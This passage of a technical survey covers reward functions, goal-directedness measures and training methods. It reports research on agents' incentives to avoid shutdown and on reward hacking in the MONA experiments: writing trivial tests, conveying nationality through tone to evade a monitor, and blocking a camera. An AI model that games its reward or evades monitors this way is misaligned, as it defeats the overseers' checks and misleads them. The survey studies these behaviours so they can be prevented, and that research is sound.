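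Training still rules out many goals, so a count over all rewards could be misleading. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this by considering trained agents in new situations. Suppose an agent has trained only in x and y, then enters a building with a new room, z, and an off switch. Its experience fits many different rewards for z and off. Swapping those two rewards doesn't change how well the agent did in training, but it can change whether the agent avoids shutdown.

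In their argument, the agent visits the shutdown state only once, while it can keep returning to a state like z. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in z is worth 10 in total, so shutting down is better only if the reward for off is more than ten times the reward for z. If both rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in 20. If off gave its reward at every step, as it does in the earlier examples, shutting down would be better half the time.

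The swap can fail when rewards are negative. Suppose turning off gives a reward of −1 and each step in z gives −5. Turning off is better, because it totals −1 while staying in z forever totals −50. After the swap, turning off totals −5 and staying in z forever totals −10, so turning off is still better. An agent that gets negative reward at every step may do better by ending the task early.

Krakovna and Kramar conclude that, under some assumptions, trained agents are still likely to have incentives to seek power. Their argument is more relevant to real systems than a count over all possible rewards, because they consider only the rewards that fit what happened in training. But rewards that fit the same experience may not be equally likely to guide the trained agent, so Thorstad's question about which values an agent could easily have ended up with applies here too.

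Turner became skeptical of his earlier work, and in May 2023 he added a note to one of his 2021 posts calling its narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post had treated reward functions as if they were an agent's goals. In practice, he wrote, reward is usually used to update the network that chooses the agent's actions, and the resulting policy isn't optimal.

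## Telling goal-directed systems apart by simplicity and prediction

A trained network is rarely optimal for the reward it was trained on, but some other reward might still describe what it does. Finding a reward that fits proves little, since a reward for doing whatever the policy does always fits. A common proposal is that saying a system maximizes a reward is informative only if the reward is shorter to write down than the behavior or predicts actions nobody has seen yet.

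### A goal shorter than the behavior

Suppose a maze has 100 cells, and an agent can move in four directions from each. A table of its actions takes two bits per cell, or 200 bits. The policy-copying reward contains the table, so it takes 200 bits plus a line of instructions. It also doesn't help predict what the agent would do in a second maze.

If the agent is a maze-solver, the goal "reach the exit in as few steps as possible" predicts its actions in every maze. An observer who has the maps also needs a program that searches for shortest routes to turn the goal into actions. Suppose the goal and the program together take 5,200 bits, and a table of the agent's actions in one maze takes 200 bits. The table is much shorter for a single maze, but every new maze requires a new table, so the two descriptions are equally long after 26 mazes. After 1,000 mazes, the tables take 200,000 bits, while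 the goal and the program still take 5,200.

Shah's agent follows a randomly generated list of instructions. Such a list almost never has a description much shorter than itself, so a reward that singles it out has to be about as long as the list.

A short description doesn't have to mention a goal, though. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" gets an agent out of many mazes without any search program. In the two rooms, the rule "always move" is about as short as the reward "1 for each move", so describing the behavior by its reward doesn't make the description shorter.

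### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. It started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing from its physical workings and predicting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead, but saying that it wants to win at Go is still a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

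In the formal version, an observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and makes random mistakes at some rate. Let M_d be the probability that the devices, averaged by their prior weights, assign to the observed behavior, and let M_g be the same for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

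P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Simpler devices get larger prior weights. For example, a device whose description takes ℓ bits can have a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device's next move depended on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better prediction.

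| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favors an agent by more than 900 to 1. For the random moves, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device, but this means little because guessing every move with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either the agent or the device explanation.

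The result can depend on which agents the observer considered. One path headed for a balloon and then turned toward a second one. Agents with a single goal scored 92.1 on it, worse than the devices' 64.5, but agents that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3, better than either. The result also depended on every goal on the list being a place. If the list had included "make exactly these moves", an agent could have explained any path.

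The contrast nearly disappears if the observer considers every device that a computer could simulate. One such device is a program that contains a goal and a planner. Its description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalizes slow computation, which makes a device less probable the longer it spends planning. But if agents' planning time is not penalized too, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest offsetting this by, for example, counting the length of an agent's utility function twice. The right size for the correction depends on a judgment about which systems ought to count as agents.

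### Which planner goes with which reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could use simplicity to infer what a person wants from what she does. They described a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer can narrow down the reward if he knows the planner. Otherwise, he can't rule out any reward, because the planner might ignore the reward.

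One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are always about as simple as any pair that fits. For the two-room agent that always moves, they are:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always move, whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving, 0 for staying |
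| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving, 0 for staying |

The proof starts from the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any absurd pair. So each absurd pair is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. This assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those steps are short. Somebody could instead design a language that encodes the right pair as a single character.

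The same reasoning limits what the maze example shows. If the length of a policy means the length of the shortest program that computes it, a policy can't be much longer than a planner and a goal that produce it, because running them computes the policy. The maze-solver's goal is far shorter than 1,000 tables, but a program that searches for the exit also describes the policy. The goal saves space only if the observer already has the planner or can use one planner to predict many systems. People are in roughly this position when they predict one another.

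Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward causes another problem. A person who competently pursues a reward behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. The two descriptions are about equally long, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. Watching her in new situations doesn't help either, since both descriptions predict the same actions. An assistant that chose the wrong description would try to give her what she most wants to avoid.

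Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the right pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to record each of the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Yet people constantly judge each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation.

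### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, fix the kind of planner in advance and measure prediction instead of length. They assume that a system pursues a utility function U with some level of competence β, and is otherwise as random as possible. In an MDP, for positive β, this gives the policy that is best for U with a bonus for randomness, and a smaller bonus means a higher β. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

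MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the predicted one, and |A| is the number of actions. The average is over the situations and actions that π produces. MEG is therefore how much the prediction improves on guessing every action with equal probability, using the level of competence that predicts best.

Their example is a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted chance of going toward the cheese is e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then

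0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50,

compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would separate the two.

If the system's goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, and the choice of class can determine the result. The table gives the average MEG per step in the two rooms, for a fixed number of steps without discounting.

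| Policy | Utility gives each room a fixed value | Utility gives each action in each room a fixed value |
|---|---|---|
| Go to x and remain there | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always move | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.69 |
| Move with probability 3/4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0 | 0 |

Because the agent can reach either room from either room, a utility on rooms predicts the same chance of ending the step in x wherever the agent is now. If the starting room is random, an agent that always switches rooms ends each step in x half the time, so no such prediction does better than guessing.

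If the utility can depend on actions as well as rooms, every deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score, because MEG is highest for any uniquely optimal policy and the policy-copying reward makes any deterministic policy uniquely optimal. A random policy scores log |A| minus its average entropy per step. MEG therefore measures only how random a policy is, regardless of whether it pursues a goal.

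MacDermott and colleagues list this among the limitations of their measure, and describe it as maximal goal-directedness toward a policy's own actions. Strictly, this also requires the utility to depend on whatever the agent is responding to. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the utility depends only on which way the mouse turns. A mouse that always finds the cheese turns each way half the time, so it scores 0.

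Leaving actions out isn't always enough to avoid the trivial result. If the utility can depend on the whole sequence of rooms, it can count room changes, and the score for always moving returns to 0.69 per step. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. That requires a measure of complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that such a measure may settle little.

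One experiment, on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff, widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy's MEG each time. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. The experiment also used a small neural network to search for the utility on grid squares that gave the highest MEG. That score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better than the true one. The utility that best predicts an agent's behavior can therefore differ from the true reward, even when the agent maximizes that reward.

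### What an optimal policy reveals about its surroundings

Behavior can also carry information about the environment if an observer already knows the reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) suppose that the observer knows the states, the actions and a state-only reward that isn't constant. She doesn't know what the actions do, and considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. If she then learns that a particular deterministic policy is optimal, she gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

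In the two rooms, suppose y gives more reward and the observer doesn't know where either of two buttons leads. The best button in each room is the one more likely to take the agent to y. The policy therefore shows which button is better in each room, which is one bit per room and two bits in total. Each of the four deterministic policies is optimal in a quarter of the possible environments.

The proof compares any two policies by swapping the effects of their actions wherever the policies differ. The swap turns every environment where one policy is best into an environment where the other is, so both are best equally often. Ties have probability zero. The result holds for discounted rewards, for average rewards and, with a minor condition on the starting state, for tasks of fixed length.

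For 100 cells and four actions, the observer learns 200 bits, exactly the length of the table of actions. The optimal policy for a given state-only reward depends on the environment. Harwood and colleagues leave action-dependent rewards to later work, but the observer would learn nothing under the policy-copying reward, because it makes the same policy optimal in every environment.

The result can't help anyone recognize a maximizer, because the observer has to be told that the policy is optimal. An observer who isn't told this and knows nothing about the environment would find every policy equally likely to be optimal. The theorem also doesn't establish how an agent stores the information, or whether the agent contains anything like a map.

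### Measurements on language models

A language model's actions are the text it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring its MEG with respect to that text. Researchers have instead given models a goal and observed how hard the models tried to achieve it, or asked them which outcomes they prefer.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took the first approach. Shah was one of the coauthors. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its abilities toward a given goal, and measure it by

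GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and a model's towers average 16.5 cm but would average 17 cm if it used all its abilities. The model then scores 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it uses all the abilities it has.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distracting text and a 20% chance that an action went wrong. To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it separately on each part of the task, such as estimating one block's height, then simulated how the whole task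 would go if it did every part that well.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per model on each task and block count. Most models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining gap might have been noise. In a typical failure, a model took fewer measurements when height estimation was only the first step of a larger task. Telling the models to try harder helped only a little. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the models are now several generations old.

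The policy-copying reward is not a problem here, because the researchers chose the goal before they saw the behavior. The difficulty is separating effort from ability. If combining the parts of a task is a separate skill, a model that lacks it will look unmotivated.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these, in both orders, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They then fitted a utility to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

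P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A utility function that fit well would summarize the preferences compactly, since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the function has only 1,000 numbers. The models' answers could have failed to fit any ranking, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples had circular preferences, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each preference. Larger models also had firmer preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

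But a utility that predicts answers to such questions may not predict anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this partly by offering models, in return for better work, outcomes they had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent choices between described outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere. This is a strong objection to treating the fitted utilities as goals, since a goal should predict both stated preferences and behavior.

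Coherence also depends on the kind of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for one. Across six models, they found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' result. Numerical judgments are also a stricter test than choices, because they must be consistent about how much better one option is than another.

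A goal that predicts a model's behavior well in tests might not be the goal the model is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behavior is useful to it, which makes success in tests weaker evidence as systems become more capable. MacDermott and colleagues hope to look inside a network by measuring MEG for utilities that depend on its hidden states. They would need to choose those states carefully, because a flexible enough utility could again copy the policy if the states record the network's next action.

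## Where rewards with the same optimum train different behavior

Even if two rewards fit a system's behavior equally well, training on them can produce different systems. A perfectly trained agent would behave the same way under two rewards with the same optimal policy, but only at one discount factor and in one environment.

### How far ahead training looks

Suppose an agent chooses between action a, which scores 0.6 and ends the task, and action b, which scores 0.5 and leads to one more step worth 1. With discount factor γ, the return is 0.6 for a and 0.5 + γ for b. An agent that considers only the immediate score (γ = 0) takes a, while one that adds up all the scores (γ = 1) takes b, for a total of 1.5. The choice switches at γ = 0.1.

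Folding the last action into the state multiplies both returns by γ. The choice therefore stays the same unless γ = 0, in which case the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a.

Rewards that depend on longer records can be more sensitive to the discount. To express her wish for exactly two moves in three steps, Alice divided each reward by its discount. With γ = 0.9, reaching two moves earns 11.1 at the second step or 12.3 at the third, and making a third move earns −12.3. If someone trains an agent on these rewards with γ = 0.4, three moves in a row, which Alice doesn't want, have a return of 2.5, while move, stay, move, which she does want, has a return of 2.0.

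Penalizing each departure from a policy avoids this problem, because an agent that follows the policy is never penalized. That policy is therefore best no matter how far ahead the agent looks. So if a policy maximizes such a reward, we can't infer from this how far ahead the agent looked during training.

That distance matters for safety. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and some hacks take several steps to set up. In the example, b might score well later because it lets the agent tamper with the scoring system. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximizes only

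r(s,a) + approval(s,a),

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An overseer who sees no good reason for b adds nothing, and a wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If b is useful for a reason the overseer understands, she can add 1, and b wins. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but training favors only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the best expected return available from the next state. If approval instead equals an expert's expected return from the next state, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

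The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. This model earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

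In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances less favorably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

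The third was a small grid where the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended, and with a longer one it learned to block the camera. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

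*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the released results for neural networks on this grid. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, compared with 0% for MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned estimate. The best such run showed no hacking but produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is weak evidence about whether hacking would return with more training.

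Approval that depends on results can bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each application and used the score of its decision as approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as code that contains the expected answers to the tests. And it may miss excellent plans that no overseer understands, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

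### How quickly training finds the optimum

Suppose the two-room agent earns 1 for moving ten times in a row, and staying ends the attempt. An agent that chooses by coin toss at each step succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and otherwise earns 0. Potential shaping gives it feedback much sooner. Let the state record the number of moves so far, and let the potential be a tenth of that number, or 0 once the attempt ends. Without discounting, the agent then earns 0.1 for each move and loses everything it has earned in the attempt if it stays. Always moving is optimal under both rewards, but the shaped reward is higher for moving than for staying from the first step.

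Developers who train language models to solve problems face a similar choice between outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer, and process supervision, which scores each step of the reasoning. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and a process reward is a sum of the step scores. If the state is all the text so far, it already includes the model's past actions, so they don't need to be folded in separately.

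Process supervision seems as if it should need much less data. However, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that for learning from a fixed set of recorded histories, the advantage is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Their method looks for rewards on single steps that add up to the recorded totals, then gives these rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most proportional to

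√(H³C/n),

where H is the number of steps and n is the number of histories. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state at a given step and how often the data contain it.

For example, suppose the data come from an agent in the original two rooms, where staying doesn't end the attempt, that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to move or stay, while the policy always moves. At each step, the policy moves from x half the time and the data contain that move a quarter of the time, so C is 2. If the state records the whole history, C rises to 1,024 after ten steps, because any particular ten-step history of moves is 1,024 times as likely under the policy as in the data.

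The proof depends on different histories passing through the same state. Given that state, what happened before it is independent of what happens after it, so errors in the estimated rewards can't keep canceling out unless the errors before the state and the errors after it are each nearly constant. This argument doesn't apply to histories that never share a state. Jia and colleagues note that when each token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step, a language model's last state contains the whole history. Their guarantee is much weaker in that case.

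Learning from outcomes can be harder for an agent that has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a single set of data could cover everything the possible policies do. However, they also construct a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters under outcome supervision, but only polynomially under process supervision. They show that an agent that learns a reward model before exploring can get stuck and never collect the data it needs.

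Developers can also derive step rewards from outcomes by finishing a partial solution many times and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues compare two rewards based on a policy μ. The first is Qμ(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following μ. The second is the advantage, Qμ(s,a) − Vμ(s), where Vμ(s) is the expected return when following μ from s onward.

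Suppose a task has three steps and the agent's only real choice comes at the first. Under μ, it chooses to wait.

| First choice | True rewards | True total | Total if Q is the reward | Total if the advantage is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Collect now | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

When Q is the reward, the agent is credited with the 0.8 that lies ahead at every step, so it does better by waiting. The advantage subtracts the value the agent already had, which is a form of potential shaping and leaves the best choice unchanged. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy μ works as a reward, and that using Q instead can lose a third or more of the largest possible return.

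*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process rewards as a direct application of potential shaping, with the same guarantee that the best policy still maximizes correct answers. That guarantee holds if the model is rewarded for changes in a potential that returns to 0 at the end, but it doesn't hold for step scores in general. If each valid step earns 0.1, a solution with twenty valid steps earns 2 for its reasoning and one with five earns 0.5, so the reward encourages padding. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning.

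The evidence from reasoning models doesn't favor one kind of reward in every case. In an experiment described in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of solutions to mathematics problems. Verifiers trained on these checks improved performance by about 8% compared with verifiers trained on final answers. But the experiment compared ways to train the verifier, which judges solutions. The model that writes the solutions could respond differently to the two kinds of reward.

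*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the reward used in reinforcement learning. Rewarding only final answers made performance on abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts, worse than it was before the training. Giving the process reward a weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the decline.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists outcome reward models as easier to hack than process reward models, while *VeriGate* (2026) calls outcome rewards difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy and warns that learned process rewards can be biased. These claims are compatible because a learned model of good outcomes can make mistakes that an exact check of the answer wouldn't.

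### Moving the reward to another environment

A designer who wants the two-room agent to keep moving can record its last action and give a reward of 1 if that action was a move. She can instead record the previous room and give a reward of 1 if the room has changed. The two rewards agree on every possible history while the door works. If someone locks the door, the first reward is still 1 for each attempt to move, while the second is 0.

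The same thing can happen to a reward learned from behavior. Suppose a corridor also leads from x to y but takes one step longer than the door. The true reward is 1 for each step in y. An observer watches an expert use the door and then stay in y. She infers a reward of 0 for each of the expert's choices and −0.9 for staying in x or entering the corridor. With γ = 0.9 and the door open, the inferred reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping. The table gives the returns from x.

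| Plan | True reward, door open | Learned reward, door open | True reward, door locked | Learned reward, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying the door until it leads to y | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the corridor to y | 8.1 | −0.9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Stay in x | 0 | −9 | 0 | −9 |

With the door locked, the corridor is better under the true reward, but an agent trained on the learned reward pushes at the door forever because that reward scores the action as if it still led to y. If the shaping term used the room the agent actually reached, each failed attempt would carry a penalty of 0.9, and the corridor would be the better choice.

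Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this problem by learning state-only rewards. Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behavior from an agent's, and rewards the agent for behavior that looks like the expert's. The classifier uses a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The h terms absorb the shaping, and g is the reward to reuse elsewhere.

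A state-only reward can provably transfer to any environment with the same states, provided that the true reward is also state-only. The expert must maximize return plus a bonus for randomness, and any two states must be connected by a chain in which each neighboring pair can be reached in one step from a common state. Under these conditions, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true reward plus a constant.

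Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward must be state-only if it gives the right policy under all transition probabilities. This is too strong, because potential shaping that uses the actual next state also preserves the optimal policy under all transition probabilities.

In one experiment, an agent had to go left around a wall to reach a goal in a maze. The researchers then changed the wall so that the agent had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

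In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned a reward for running, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. When retrained on the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl with its back legs, and scored 130. Training on the true reward scored 316, and reusing the old policy scored −59. State-only rewards did worse than rewards that could depend on actions on some tasks where nothing changed. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could depend on actions.

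*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that AIRL assumes the true reward is state-only. A reward of 1 per move violates this assumption in the original two rooms. Folding actions into states can restore it, but the designer must decide whether the state should record attempts to move or changes of room. She can't determine which one matters from a demonstration with a working door, because every attempt to move succeeds.

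Demonstrations in more than one environment can distinguish between such rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each available set of transition probabilities, then collect more under the sets that should most reduce their uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on how much data this takes, with a rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In their experiments, the method substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In the corridor example, one demonstration with the door locked would be enough to reject the learned reward, because the expert would take the corridor.
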